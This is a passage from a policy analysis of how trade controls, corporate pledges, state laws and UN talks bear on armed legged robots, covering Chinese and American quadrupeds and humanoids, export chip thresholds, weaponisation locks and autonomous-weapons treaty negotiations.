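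This approach gives more weight to the designer's purpose than to the machine's ability. Two quadrupeds could carry the same load, climb the same stairs and run the same locomotion policy, yet only the one designed for soldiers would be on the military list. A civilian quadruped can become a military product if someone modifies it for combat, but the exporter of the unmodified robot may have no reason to expect the modification.

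The European Union uses the Wassenaar lists and adds a rule for unlisted goods. An exporter needs permission if the authorities have told it that the goods may become part of military equipment in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows this must report it to the authorities. It is unclear whether the rule covers exports to China, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo is a political declaration and member states differ on how it applies to dual-use goods.

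From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most networked products sold in the EU to meet security standards, wherever the makers are based. The EU does not appear to have banned foreign-made robots as the United States has, so a Chinese company could keep selling robots there by meeting those standards, without a factory in Europe. The act does not cover products made solely for defence.

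### China's controls and countermeasures

China can also restrict exports of robots and their parts. At the end of November 2026, it announced restrictions on exports of legged robots, Reuters reported. For buyers outside the United States, these could matter more than the FCC's ban, since China makes nearly all the cheap models. They came four months after the ban, but the timing doesn't prove that they were retaliation. China similarly restricted drone exports in 2023 and 2024, introducing licences for some models and forbidding exporters to ship any civilian drone that they knew the buyer would use for military purposes.

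China's dual-use controls have already affected American robots through the magnets in their motors. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for certain rare earths and magnets containing them. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that month that the rule had delayed work on the Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use.

China's clearest countermeasure in 2026 came on 22 June, two weeks after the Pentagon put Unitree and other Chinese companies on its list. The commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including Red Cat Holdings, Teal Drones and USA Rare Earth. The ban also forbids people in other countries to pass such goods from China on to these companies. On the same day, the finance ministry barred government purchases of products made by 46 American entities, mostly defence contractors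 and their affiliates. Arnold & Porter says both measures were probably a response to the Pentagon's list, but notes that they concentrate on industries that already did little trade with China.

The immediate response to the FCC's ban seems to have been milder. News Radio 570 WWNC's *FCC Bans Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that China criticised the ban as harmful to its interests.

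### Following two robots to their buyers

Suppose Unitree finishes a new 20 kg quadruped in Hangzhou in December 2026 and offers it to an American university. The robot is mobile, networked and foreign-made, so the seller can't get the FCC authorisation needed to sell it in the United States. The university could buy an older approved model, or perhaps import a few of the new ones under the research exception. The Pentagon's listing of Unitree would not prevent either option. If the American Security Robotics Act became law, a laboratory that depended on National Science Foundation grants could, after a year, no longer use that money to buy even the older model or to run the ones it already had.

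A city police force would face the same ban on the new model, because only federal buyers are exempt. It could buy the older model with city money, and the pending act would only stop it from using federal grants. The FCC's ban does not apply to the US Army, but the rule on listed companies forbids the Army to buy the robot directly from Unitree. Until the end of June 2027, the Army could still buy it from an independent reseller, unless another purchasing rule prohibited this.

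If Unitree offered the robot to the Cambodian army, the FCC's ban and the Pentagon's list would not apply to the sale, since it would be between China and Cambodia. US export rules would apply only if the robot contained enough controlled American parts or technology, and for most destinations the threshold is 25 percent of its value. Otherwise, China would decide whether to allow the sale under its new restrictions on legged robots. If Norinco were selling an armed robot wolf, China's arms export rules would apply instead.

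An American company that wanted to export an unarmed civilian quadruped of a similar size could probably send one to a British university without a licence, and quite possibly to the British army too. It would need a licence to send one to Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List. It would have to check whether the military end-use rule covers the robot before sending one to the Cambodian army. If the company had designed the robot for combat, it would need a licence for the Chinese and Cambodian sales, though perhaps not for the British ones.

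Finally, suppose that each buyer bolts on a rifle. The university and the police force would not break any of these trade rules, although gun laws or the maker's terms of sale might stop them. If the export licence required a promise from the Cambodian army, adding the rifle might break it, and the army could then lose access to spare parts and further robots. If no licence was needed, the army may have made no such promise. An American exporter that fitted the rifle before shipping would have turned a civilian product into a military one and would usually need an arms export licence, but only because the robot was leaving the country.

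## Do trade controls make armed robots less likely?

Trade controls probably don't make armed robots much less likely. A control does so only if it deprives someone of a machine, part, income or skill that they need and can't easily get elsewhere. Most current controls don't do that, though some protect data or help American manufacturers.

The House Select Committee on China has published endorsements of the GUARD Act, the bill aimed at Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds. In them, supporters argue for protecting industry, protecting data or slowing a rival army, but none calls for fewer armed robots in general. The chief executive of Agility, an American humanoid maker, welcomed the bill as "an important market signal". A researcher at the Hudson Institute warned that the PLA could take control of robots in American homes, and another at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) warned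 that civilian robotics companies were helping to modernise the PLA.

### Would losing American customers slow China down?

At the March 2026 House hearing where Fenkell (2026) spoke for the data company Scale AI, former White House China official Rush Doshi argued for cutting off sales. He said every Unitree robot in an American warehouse helps pay for research with military uses and supplies data for improving the machines. If he is right, a ban would leave Unitree with less money and data, so its robots would improve more slowly and the PLA would eventually have fewer or worse ones.

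The American ban will reduce Unitree's income, but only by a small amount. American customers provided 13.3 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. That is about $33 million. At recent margins, losing all of it would reduce Unitree's gross profit by $17 million to $19 million a year, or about a quarter of what the company now spends on research. But Unitree raised about $890 million from its share listing, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier. At that rate of growth, it would make up the lost sales in about three months. The loss will also be gradual, because the ban leaves older models on the market.

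Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told Chan that the ban removes "an important future market" but won't materially slow China's development of humanoids, because Chinese makers have a large manufacturing base at home and can export elsewhere. But overseas sales were consistently above 40 percent of Unitree's revenue in the years before its listing, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. A ban that Europe, Japan and South Korea joined would hurt Unitree far more than the American one alone.

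Even if trade controls greatly weakened Unitree, they would not necessarily weaken the PLA. Norinco and the other state arms companies that developed the robot wolves don't depend on American laboratories or police forces for income. China's official defence budget was about $245 billion in 2025, so the PLA could pay for robot research itself. Parts suppliers are a more plausible link between American sales and the PLA. Michael Robbins, who heads AUVSI, an association of drone and robot companies, told the March hearing that the PLA often fits its robots with lidar from Hesai, a Chinese company that also sells widely in the United States. The FCC's ban doesn't stop those sales, because it does not list parts separately.

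The argument about data is weaker than the one about money. Fenkell put China's share of the commercially available data for training robots at about 90 percent, and said Chinese companies produce it for 60 percent less than American ones can. (These are Scale AI's own estimates, and it sells such data.)

Boston Dynamics' chief lawyer, Fiorillo (2026), told Congress in June that robots improve fastest when they do real work, and that China wants 10,000 humanoids deployed in more than 100 kinds of work by the end of the year. China has also told state-owned companies to open their sites for robot training. Unitree sold more than 23,000 robots in 2025 alone. Its main American distributor, RoboStore, has sold just over 1,500 in all, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026).

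American laboratories also help Unitree by publishing software that runs on its robots. If they switched to other machines, some of that free work would benefit Unitree's competitors instead. This shift may be the main way an import ban slows the company, but it will take years, and Chinese laboratories will keep writing software for Chinese robots.

### Parts that China still buys abroad

Export controls could work better than import bans if Chinese makers needed something they couldn't replace. FDD's *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026) recommends controls on software and components, particularly the advanced sensors that humanoids use for fine movements. It calls for Japan, Germany and South Korea to take part, because they also supply the industry. Cheung proposed similar controls in 2025 on items including AI chips, actuators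 and navigation sensors.

A part's share of a robot's cost is a poor guide to its importance. Kharon reports that imported materials make up only about 20 percent of Unitree's purchases. Sun argues that no American list can dismantle a supply chain that a company has already brought in-house. But a robot with 95 percent of its parts is useless if the missing 5 percent includes the only computer that can run its software.

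The parts China finds hardest to make matter most for humanoids. Unitree's quadrupeds can largely do without precision gears and separate force sensors, so even a complete ban on exporting those parts to China would do little to stop the PLA from putting rifles on robot dogs, which it already does. A ban might delay humanoids that can load a weapon or open a door.

The delay might be short. Chinese gear makers were already catching up by early 2025, and a foreign ban would give robot companies a strong reason to buy from them. Another weakness of controls on named companies, which Sun stresses, is that the government lists firms one by one while new ones keep appearing. Fiorillo counts dozens of Chinese humanoid makers. This objection applies to the Entity List and the Pentagon's list, but not to the FCC's ban, which covers a whole category of robots.

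### The computer inside the robot

American officials discuss chips more than any other dependency. Unitree's prospectus says that one of its main electrical suppliers provides foreign-brand computer modules. According to Kharon, the only foreign brand in that supplier's related online listings is Nvidia's Jetson. Jetsons are small computers that run AI models inside a machine. The basic G1 can walk without one because a Chinese-designed Rockchip processor controls its movement, but Unitree adds a Jetson to the version for researchers. Nvidia says its newer Jetson Thor can run vision-language-action models such as GR00T N1.5 on the robot itself.

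Current American rules probably don't cover these modules. According to Compute Law Blog, they restrict chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 1,600 or more can also be restricted if they are small for their performance. But the rules as written in 2023 exempt chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

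*NVIDIA expands Jetson Thor lineup with T3000 and T2000 AI* (Mitchell, 2026) gives speeds of 865 trillion four-bit operations a second for the new T3000 and about 2,000 trillion for the fastest module in the range. Multiplying by four bits gives export-control scores of 3,460 and 8,000. Nvidia's advertised speeds normally assume a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the count, but the shortcut is excluded under the export rules. Without it, the fastest module's score falls from 8,000, which looks too high to export freely, to about 4,000. By this estimate, a Chinese civilian company can buy even the fastest Jetson without a licence, provided that the company is not on the Entity List and the module is not for military use.

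To close this gap, Doshi suggested considering controls on the chips that run AI models in advanced robots. Such a rule would be easier to enforce against a mass-market manufacturer than against an army. TrendForce reports that Unitree wants to make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year within five years. It could hardly smuggle in a module for each. An army that wanted 1,000 armed robots would need only 1,000 modules, each smaller than a credit card. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can search for targets by itself, contained a Jetson module, even though sanctions forbid selling these modules to Russia.

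Licences with conditions are also hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) examines rules that let Nvidia sell some data-centre chips to China if buyers identify the final users. It concludes that checking who the final users are inside China is very difficult, because companies can redirect chips after import or hide the real buyer behind a shell company. A robot module is smaller and cheaper than a data-centre chip and has many more legitimate buyers, including makers of farm machinery and surgical equipment.

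It is unclear how well Chinese substitutes would work. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese chip designer, advertises 560 trillion operations a second for its most powerful car chip. That is more than the slowest Jetson in Mitchell's range, at 70 trillion, but less than the fastest. But companies count operations differently, and developers would have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. There seems to be no public test of Horizon's chip and a Jetson in the same robot.

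Doshi cites a much larger gap in data-centre chips, where the best American designs are four to five times as capable as China's best. Huawei will probably produce only 1 to 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This gap could hold back Chinese companies that train large robot models, but training a robot to walk takes much less computing power. Nvidia trained its G1 controller on 128 processors for a week, or about 21,500 processor-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. When Doshi testified, Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips over the internet.

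A quadruped whose rifle a soldier aims by radio needs very little computing power. Chip controls would most affect robots that have to understand a room or handle objects without help, so they might delay some autonomous weapons without affecting remote-controlled ones. That delay would still matter to people who mainly fear machines that choose their own targets. But recognising a vehicle or a person takes far less computing than tidying a kitchen, so robots could be usable as autonomous weapons long before they can do housework well.

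### What happened with drones

The United States has restricted Chinese drones for longer than Chinese robots. In 2019, Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, and in 2023 it extended the ban to other federal agencies. The Commerce Department put DJI, the largest drone maker, on the Entity List in 2020. The FCC did not block new foreign models until December 2025, so it is too early to judge the import ban, and the evidence so far is mostly about the purchasing bans and the Entity List.

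Despite those earlier measures, DJI still sold more than half of all drones in the United States in 2024, Reuters reported. Buyers who had to switch often paid more. When Florida made its public agencies give up Chinese drones in 2023, police complained that the approved models cost more and did less, and the state set aside $25 million to help replace the old ones.

American production grew mainly for government customers. Skydio, the best-known American maker of small drones, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to focus on companies, police and armed forces. The restrictions gave such firms a protected set of buyers, but not the huge consumer market that helped DJI cut its costs.

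The restrictions had no visible effect on the battlefield. DJI itself suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using its drones, buying them through other countries. By 2025 Ukrainian factories were making millions of small drones a year, largely from Chinese parts. China's export controls made some parts harder to get and encouraged Ukrainian companies to make more of them at home. In this case, controls mainly changed where armies got their drones and had much less effect on how many they used.

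Robbins drew a different lesson at the March hearing, saying that subsidised Chinese drones had "decimated" American manufacturing and that there was still time to prevent this in robotics. The point about timing is reasonable, since the robot ban came while the market was young, and American companies may find it easier to keep customers than DJI's rivals did to win them back. But the argument is about who makes the robots. Drones spread through armies because they were cheap and useful in war, and if quadrupeds became equally useful, they would probably spread too, whoever made them.

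### What the controls cost at home

The robot ban will probably affect researchers first. RoboStore's customers include more than 150 universities, among them Harvard and MIT. At list prices, $100,000 buys seven basic G1s or 62 of the cheapest Go2s, but is slightly less than the price of one Spot. Laboratories usually need more expensive versions, but the price gap is still large. They can keep their current robots and buy older models, so the ban will hurt them more as those models become outdated.

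Fiorillo's account of how Boston Dynamics lost these customers supports the researchers' side as well as the company's. Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022, until laboratories decided cheaper Chinese robots were "good enough". Fiorillo considers this a warning for other industries, but it also means many laboratories preferred several ordinary robots to one excellent one, and the ban will eventually take that choice away. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, objects that a purchasing ban makes American research more expensive without making American robots better or cheaper.

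The ban may still encourage companies to build robots in the United States. RoboStore plans to produce its own on Long Island. But Knuhtsen told Martina that building up American robot manufacturing would take more than trade barriers, partly because American investors prefer software start-ups with high returns. Most of the experts Martina interviewed supported the ban but thought it was not enough. Fiorillo also asks for tax credits, government purchases and help for domestic suppliers.

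The basic designs are already public, so controls on knowledge would come too late to contain them. None of the researchers who spoke to Martina asked for secrecy. Secrecy might keep a future breakthrough from the PLA for a while, but it would also keep that breakthrough from the American companies that are supposed to catch up.

China can retaliate by withholding parts that American manufacturers still buy there. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for new suppliers. Robot makers also depend on China for magnets. Cheung estimates that each of Tesla's Optimus humanoids needs about 4.5 kg of high-performance magnets, so 10,000 robots would need 45 tonnes. That is less than 0.1% of the 64,000 tonnes China made in 2022, so China could withhold it with little effect on its own industry. But a modest factory in an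 allied country could supply that much, so this dependency is easier to fix than China's overall dominance suggests.

For this reason, Doshi and Gavin Kenneally of Ghost Robotics want the United States to work with allies. Doshi suggested that the FCC exempt trusted suppliers in allied countries. The FCC instead adopted a ban that treats South Korean motors and Japanese gears as foreign parts, which makes that cooperation harder unless the Pentagon grants many exceptions.

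### One measure, several aims

The same measure can do well by one aim and badly by another.

| | Protecting data | Protecting American makers | Slowing the PLA | Fewer armed robots anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | helps, for new models only | helps at home, not abroad | very little | little, and possibly the reverse |
| Federal purchasing ban | helps inside federal agencies | helps a little | almost nothing | almost nothing |
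| Controls on chips and precision parts | no effect | may provoke retaliation | some delay, mostly for humanoids | some delay for the most autonomous |
| Lists of named companies | depends on what the list forbids | helps a little | little, unless allies join | little |

The strongest argument for trade controls is that they help protect data. If the army doesn't buy a Chinese robot, the Chinese government can't order its maker to use it to spy on an army base. But a purchasing ban doesn't protect the base from flaws in American robots, and a federal ban doesn't cover most of the places where a spy might want a camera. For example, Fiorillo mentions a data centre in Michigan that plans to use 142 Chinese humanoids. Security testing for every robot, wherever it was made, would deal with careless flaws better than a ban. Testing would be less effective at catching a hidden backdoor or a malicious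 update, which is the best reason to consider who made the robot as well.

Protecting American industry could even increase the number of armed robots. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics told the March hearing that agile robots "will eventually be useful in the battlefield", and gave this as a reason to support domestic makers. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, but a bigger American industry would give more suppliers, engineers and spare parts to companies such as Foundation, which wants to put weapons on humanoids. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China may accept that, but it wouldn't be progress toward having fewer armed robots.

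An import ban may also push Chinese makers to seek more sales in countries that screen buyers less carefully. China's new restrictions on exporting legged robots could limit this, depending on which sales China allows, but they do not restrict sales to the PLA.

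## Could pledges, laws or a treaty keep them unarmed?

Pledges and laws can keep weapons off many civilian robots. But they would not stop a determined army from putting a gun on a quadruped and firing it by remote control, and neither would the treaty that governments have been discussing at the United Nations.

### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, six companies published an open letter against arming legged robots, after videos of people strapping guns to them had spread online. The signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, and some of the videos showed their robots (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). In one from that July, a Unitree quadruped fired a weapon that a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted to it (Air Force Times, 2022).

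In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, published by Boston Dynamics, the companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They set no deadline for this work, and the letter provides for no outside checks or penalties.

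The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. On a narrow reading, this exempts the tanks and armed drones that armies already had, but not a new armed quadruped. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Fortune (2022), objected that the pledge did not rule out working with armed forces. It had earlier pointed out that Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, has a subsidiary that develops tanks. The pledge also allows a robot to find targets for someone else's gun, because the robot itself is unarmed. Vice reported that the French army had already tried Spot for reconnaissance in combat missions, and Fiorillo cites a contract to supply Spot to the Dutch defence ministry.

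Boston Dynamics has dropped at least one sale, citing its pledge. It had planned to sell Spot to a firm that equips police departments, but employees protested against a proposal to attach flash-bang grenades, which they feared police would use on demonstrators. In May 2026 the company told Semafor that it had dropped the deal because the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". The staff protest may have mattered more than the pledge, but the pledge gave the staff a strong argument.

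Unitree's record is harder to defend. Just two months after it promised to review customers' intended uses, North University of China stated a weapons purpose in documents for a Unitree purchase. Unitree may never have asked about the purpose, or the order may have come through a dealer. Unitree says third parties armed the robots shown in Chinese military footage. That may well be true, but the company had promised to watch for such customers as well as not to arm the robots itself.

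Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics still had the letter on their websites in the summer of 2026, and Van Houten (2026) reports in *Boston Dynamics* that the company still emphasises the commitment. Unitree does not appear to have withdrawn its signature. Figure, which did not sign, has a similar rule against military work. But Ghost Robotics and Foundation, which sell to armed forces or want to, did not sign either, so an army that wants an armed robot can go to them.

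### Contracts and technical locks

A contract is somewhat stronger than a pledge because the maker can enforce it. Boston Dynamics can refuse to repair or update a Spot whose owner arms it. It also bars uses that violate privacy and civil rights laws, according to its statement in RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022). These terms matter most to customers who expect to keep the robot for years, and much less to someone who needs it for an afternoon. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let people fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project, but it went ahead.

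A technical lock would be designed to stop the robot from working with a weapon. The robot could use its cameras to look for a gun, accept only accessories digitally signed by its maker, or shut down when it detected recoil. All of these would be hard to make reliable.

A lock that shuts a robot down when it detects recoil could mistake ordinary bumps and vibrations for gunfire. One rifle shot gives the gun a push of at least 3.6 newton-seconds, which would change the speed of a 35 kg robot by about 0.1 metres per second. A person brushing past could do the same, and developers train locomotion policies to ignore shoves of that kind. Ten evenly spaced pushes a second would be easier to recognise, but a hammer drill in the robot's grip would produce a similar pattern. False alarms would also annoy customers. If all 18,000 quadrupeds that Unitree sold in 2025 had such a lock, and it wrongly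 shut down one in 1,000 each day, 18 customers a day would lose the use of their robot.

A gun doesn't need to be connected to the robot electronically. It can have its own battery, radio and trigger, so the robot only has to carry it. An owner can also replace the robot's software, which research versions are built to allow. The maker could get round this by keeping the ability to switch off any robot remotely, but American security agencies fear that a hostile government would use that kind of access. A lock could still deter a hobbyist or a careless police department, though army engineers would probably get past it quickly.

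### What AI developers allow

Developers of general AI models have their own rules on weapons, and have relaxed some of them. OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on military use in January 2024, but its October 2025 usage policies still forbade customers to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons. In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic's public terms forbid using its models to design weapons, but the company has sold its models to the Pentagon.

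The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because of a dispute over exceptions to that military work. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. He did not say that such weapons would always be wrong, so better models could weaken his objection.

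OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The part it published forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends on what law and policy require, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through data centres, not on the weapons themselves. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal, saying the company had not given lethal autonomy enough thought.

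The data-centre condition matters more for robots than the rest of the wording. A walking robot that loses its radio link also loses access to any model in a data centre, so it couldn't rely on one to choose targets in a building where radio signals are jammed. But it could use a smaller model on board. Physical Intelligence has published π0 under a licence that doesn't restrict how it is used, and once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't switch it off. An army can also train its own program to recognise people. The big laboratories' rules therefore mostly govern planning, the part of the system that needs their largest models.

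### Police robots and state law

American police have killed someone with a robot at least once. In July 2016, officers in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let its police use robots with explosives in extreme cases. The question came to a public vote only because a 2021 California law requires local politicians to approve the military equipment their police use. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, banning lethal robots for the time being and sending the matter back to a committee, so a later board could change the policy again.

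Massachusetts legislators proposed a broader rule in 2023 and again for the 2025–2026 session, with support from Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union. Their bill would forbid people to make, sell or operate a robot or drone with a weapon on it. It would exempt military contractors, companies that get permission to test ways of preventing weaponisation, and officials who use robots to dispose of explosives. The bill does not appear to have become law.

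The closest federal rule covers only aircraft. Since 2018, anyone who flies a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000. No similar rule applies to walking robots, though ordinary gun and assault laws do.

A ban on armed robots can exempt the weapons that police are most likely to want. North Dakota's legislature considered banning all weapons on police drones in 2015, but the final law banned only lethal ones, so it still allowed tear gas and Tasers. A state that copied this wording for ground robots would have allowed the flash-bang grenades that Boston Dynamics' employees objected to. State laws of this kind also don't cover the armed forces.

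### The United Nations talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Most of the proposals would forbid autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and limit the rest. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's expert group, is an example. It would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Under the draft, governments should limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and number of attacks, and make sure that people can switch them off in time. One measure would restrict these weapons to "military objects". Taken literally,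 that would stop a robot from choosing which people to shoot, as the Red Cross wants, but the draft words this only as something governments "should" do.

Support for negotiating on such a text grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October 2026, 50 countries, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and Britain did not join the 50. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, told the expert group in September that its work should not lead to a legally binding instrument.

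The opponents argue that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine carries them out. But governments that agree on this can still disagree about whether a particular robot complies, and a protocol could settle some of those disputes before anyone uses the robot.

The decision came at a review conference that ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that most countries had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force still open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions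 and restrictions" was gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports the same outcome. Countries will spend two more years on a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called this a "significant achievement".

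Supporters have other routes. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a majority of the convention's parties (65) can call a negotiating conference, and 66 had said they were ready to negotiate. That is one more than needed, and some of the 66 might not want to proceed against Russia and the United States. A group of countries could also write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

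### Why remote control falls outside

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a description of the weapons it was discussing, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The weapon must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A soldier who watches through the robot's camera, aims and fires is intervening.

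The exclusion is deliberate. Diplomats began these talks because they feared that machines would decide whom to kill, and many of their governments already own armed drones that pilots fly remotely. Those governments would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that banned such drones.

The words "capable of" could still extend the description to some robots that soldiers mostly control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that what matters is what a system can do, rather than its purpose or main function. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that soldiers have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. On that reading, the description would probably apply as follows.

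| Armed quadruped | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A soldier aims and fires by radio, and the robot can't fire any other way | no |
| Software suggests targets, and the gun can't fire until a soldier approves | probably not |
| The same robot, with a setting that skips the approval | probably, even if soldiers leave the setting off |
| The robot may shoot anyone with a rifle in a building | yes |

This differs from export controls, which depend heavily on what the designer intended. It is also stricter than one possible reading of the Pentagon's directive, under which "the fighters in this building" might count as a target group that an operator had selected. But the chair was recording an understanding among diplomats, and the description allows for later changes. The article in EJIL: Talk! argues that the description leaves key questions open. For example, sensors and software in a network might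 count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could help one find a target. A civilian quadruped that sends pictures to an armed drone could raise that question.

A treaty could avoid the problem by banning all weapons on legged robots, whether a person or software fires them, since anyone can see whether a robot has legs. But no government appears to have proposed this, and an army could comply and still put the same gun and software on a wheeled robot.

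### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large and take months to build. A gun mount on a quadruped may need only a few bolts. An inspector who found 200 unarmed robots in a barracks would learn very little, since soldiers could fit the guns that evening.

The software is even harder to check. In the table above, the robots in the second and third rows could look identical, with the same camera, rifle and radio. Even if an army let foreigners read the code, which few would, it could install a different version after they left. Battlefield evidence may be better, but it can also be unclear. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, and that they were programmed to attack without a data link. Outsiders still don't know whether any of them chose a target by itself.

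The December 2025 draft largely leaves checking to the armed forces. Each government would review the legality of its own weapons and have internal procedures to investigate incidents. Exchanging information with other governments would be voluntary.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to get more evidence without revealing secrets. For each attack, an army would save a file showing what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. It would keep the file secret but immediately hand over a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code. If someone later alleged that a robot had killed a civilian on its own, investigators could ask for the file and check whether it matched the hash.

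This would make it hard to rewrite a record. It wouldn't reveal attacks that the army never recorded, and a genuine record of an operator pressing "approve" doesn't prove the operator looked carefully. It would also work badly for robots that lose contact, which are the most likely to be acting alone. A hardware trigger that only a person can operate would be easier to inspect than software, though inspectors would have to trust that the army had put it on every robot.

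### Two earlier bans

In 1995, members of the same UN convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. Norinco, which now makes robot wolves, was then offering a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the United States was also developing laser weapons. The United States cancelled one of its main programmes that autumn, and China later joined the ban. Blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war, even though the ban has no inspectors and a laser is easy to hide.

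It helped that armies gave up little. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

The rules on submarines did not hold. In the 1930s the main naval powers, including Germany, Britain and the United States, agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe, with narrow exceptions. Following the rule usually meant surfacing and giving up surprise, a submarine's main advantage, and submarines had no room for the people they were supposed to protect. Germany soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not base his sentence on that, partly because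 the Allies had done the same.

A ban on arming legged robots would be more like the ban on lasers, at least for now, because drones and wheeled vehicles can do most of the same jobs. A rule that a person must approve every shot would be more like the one on submarines. An army could follow it with little disadvantage while its radios worked, but once the enemy began jamming them, following it would leave the army's robots unable to shoot.
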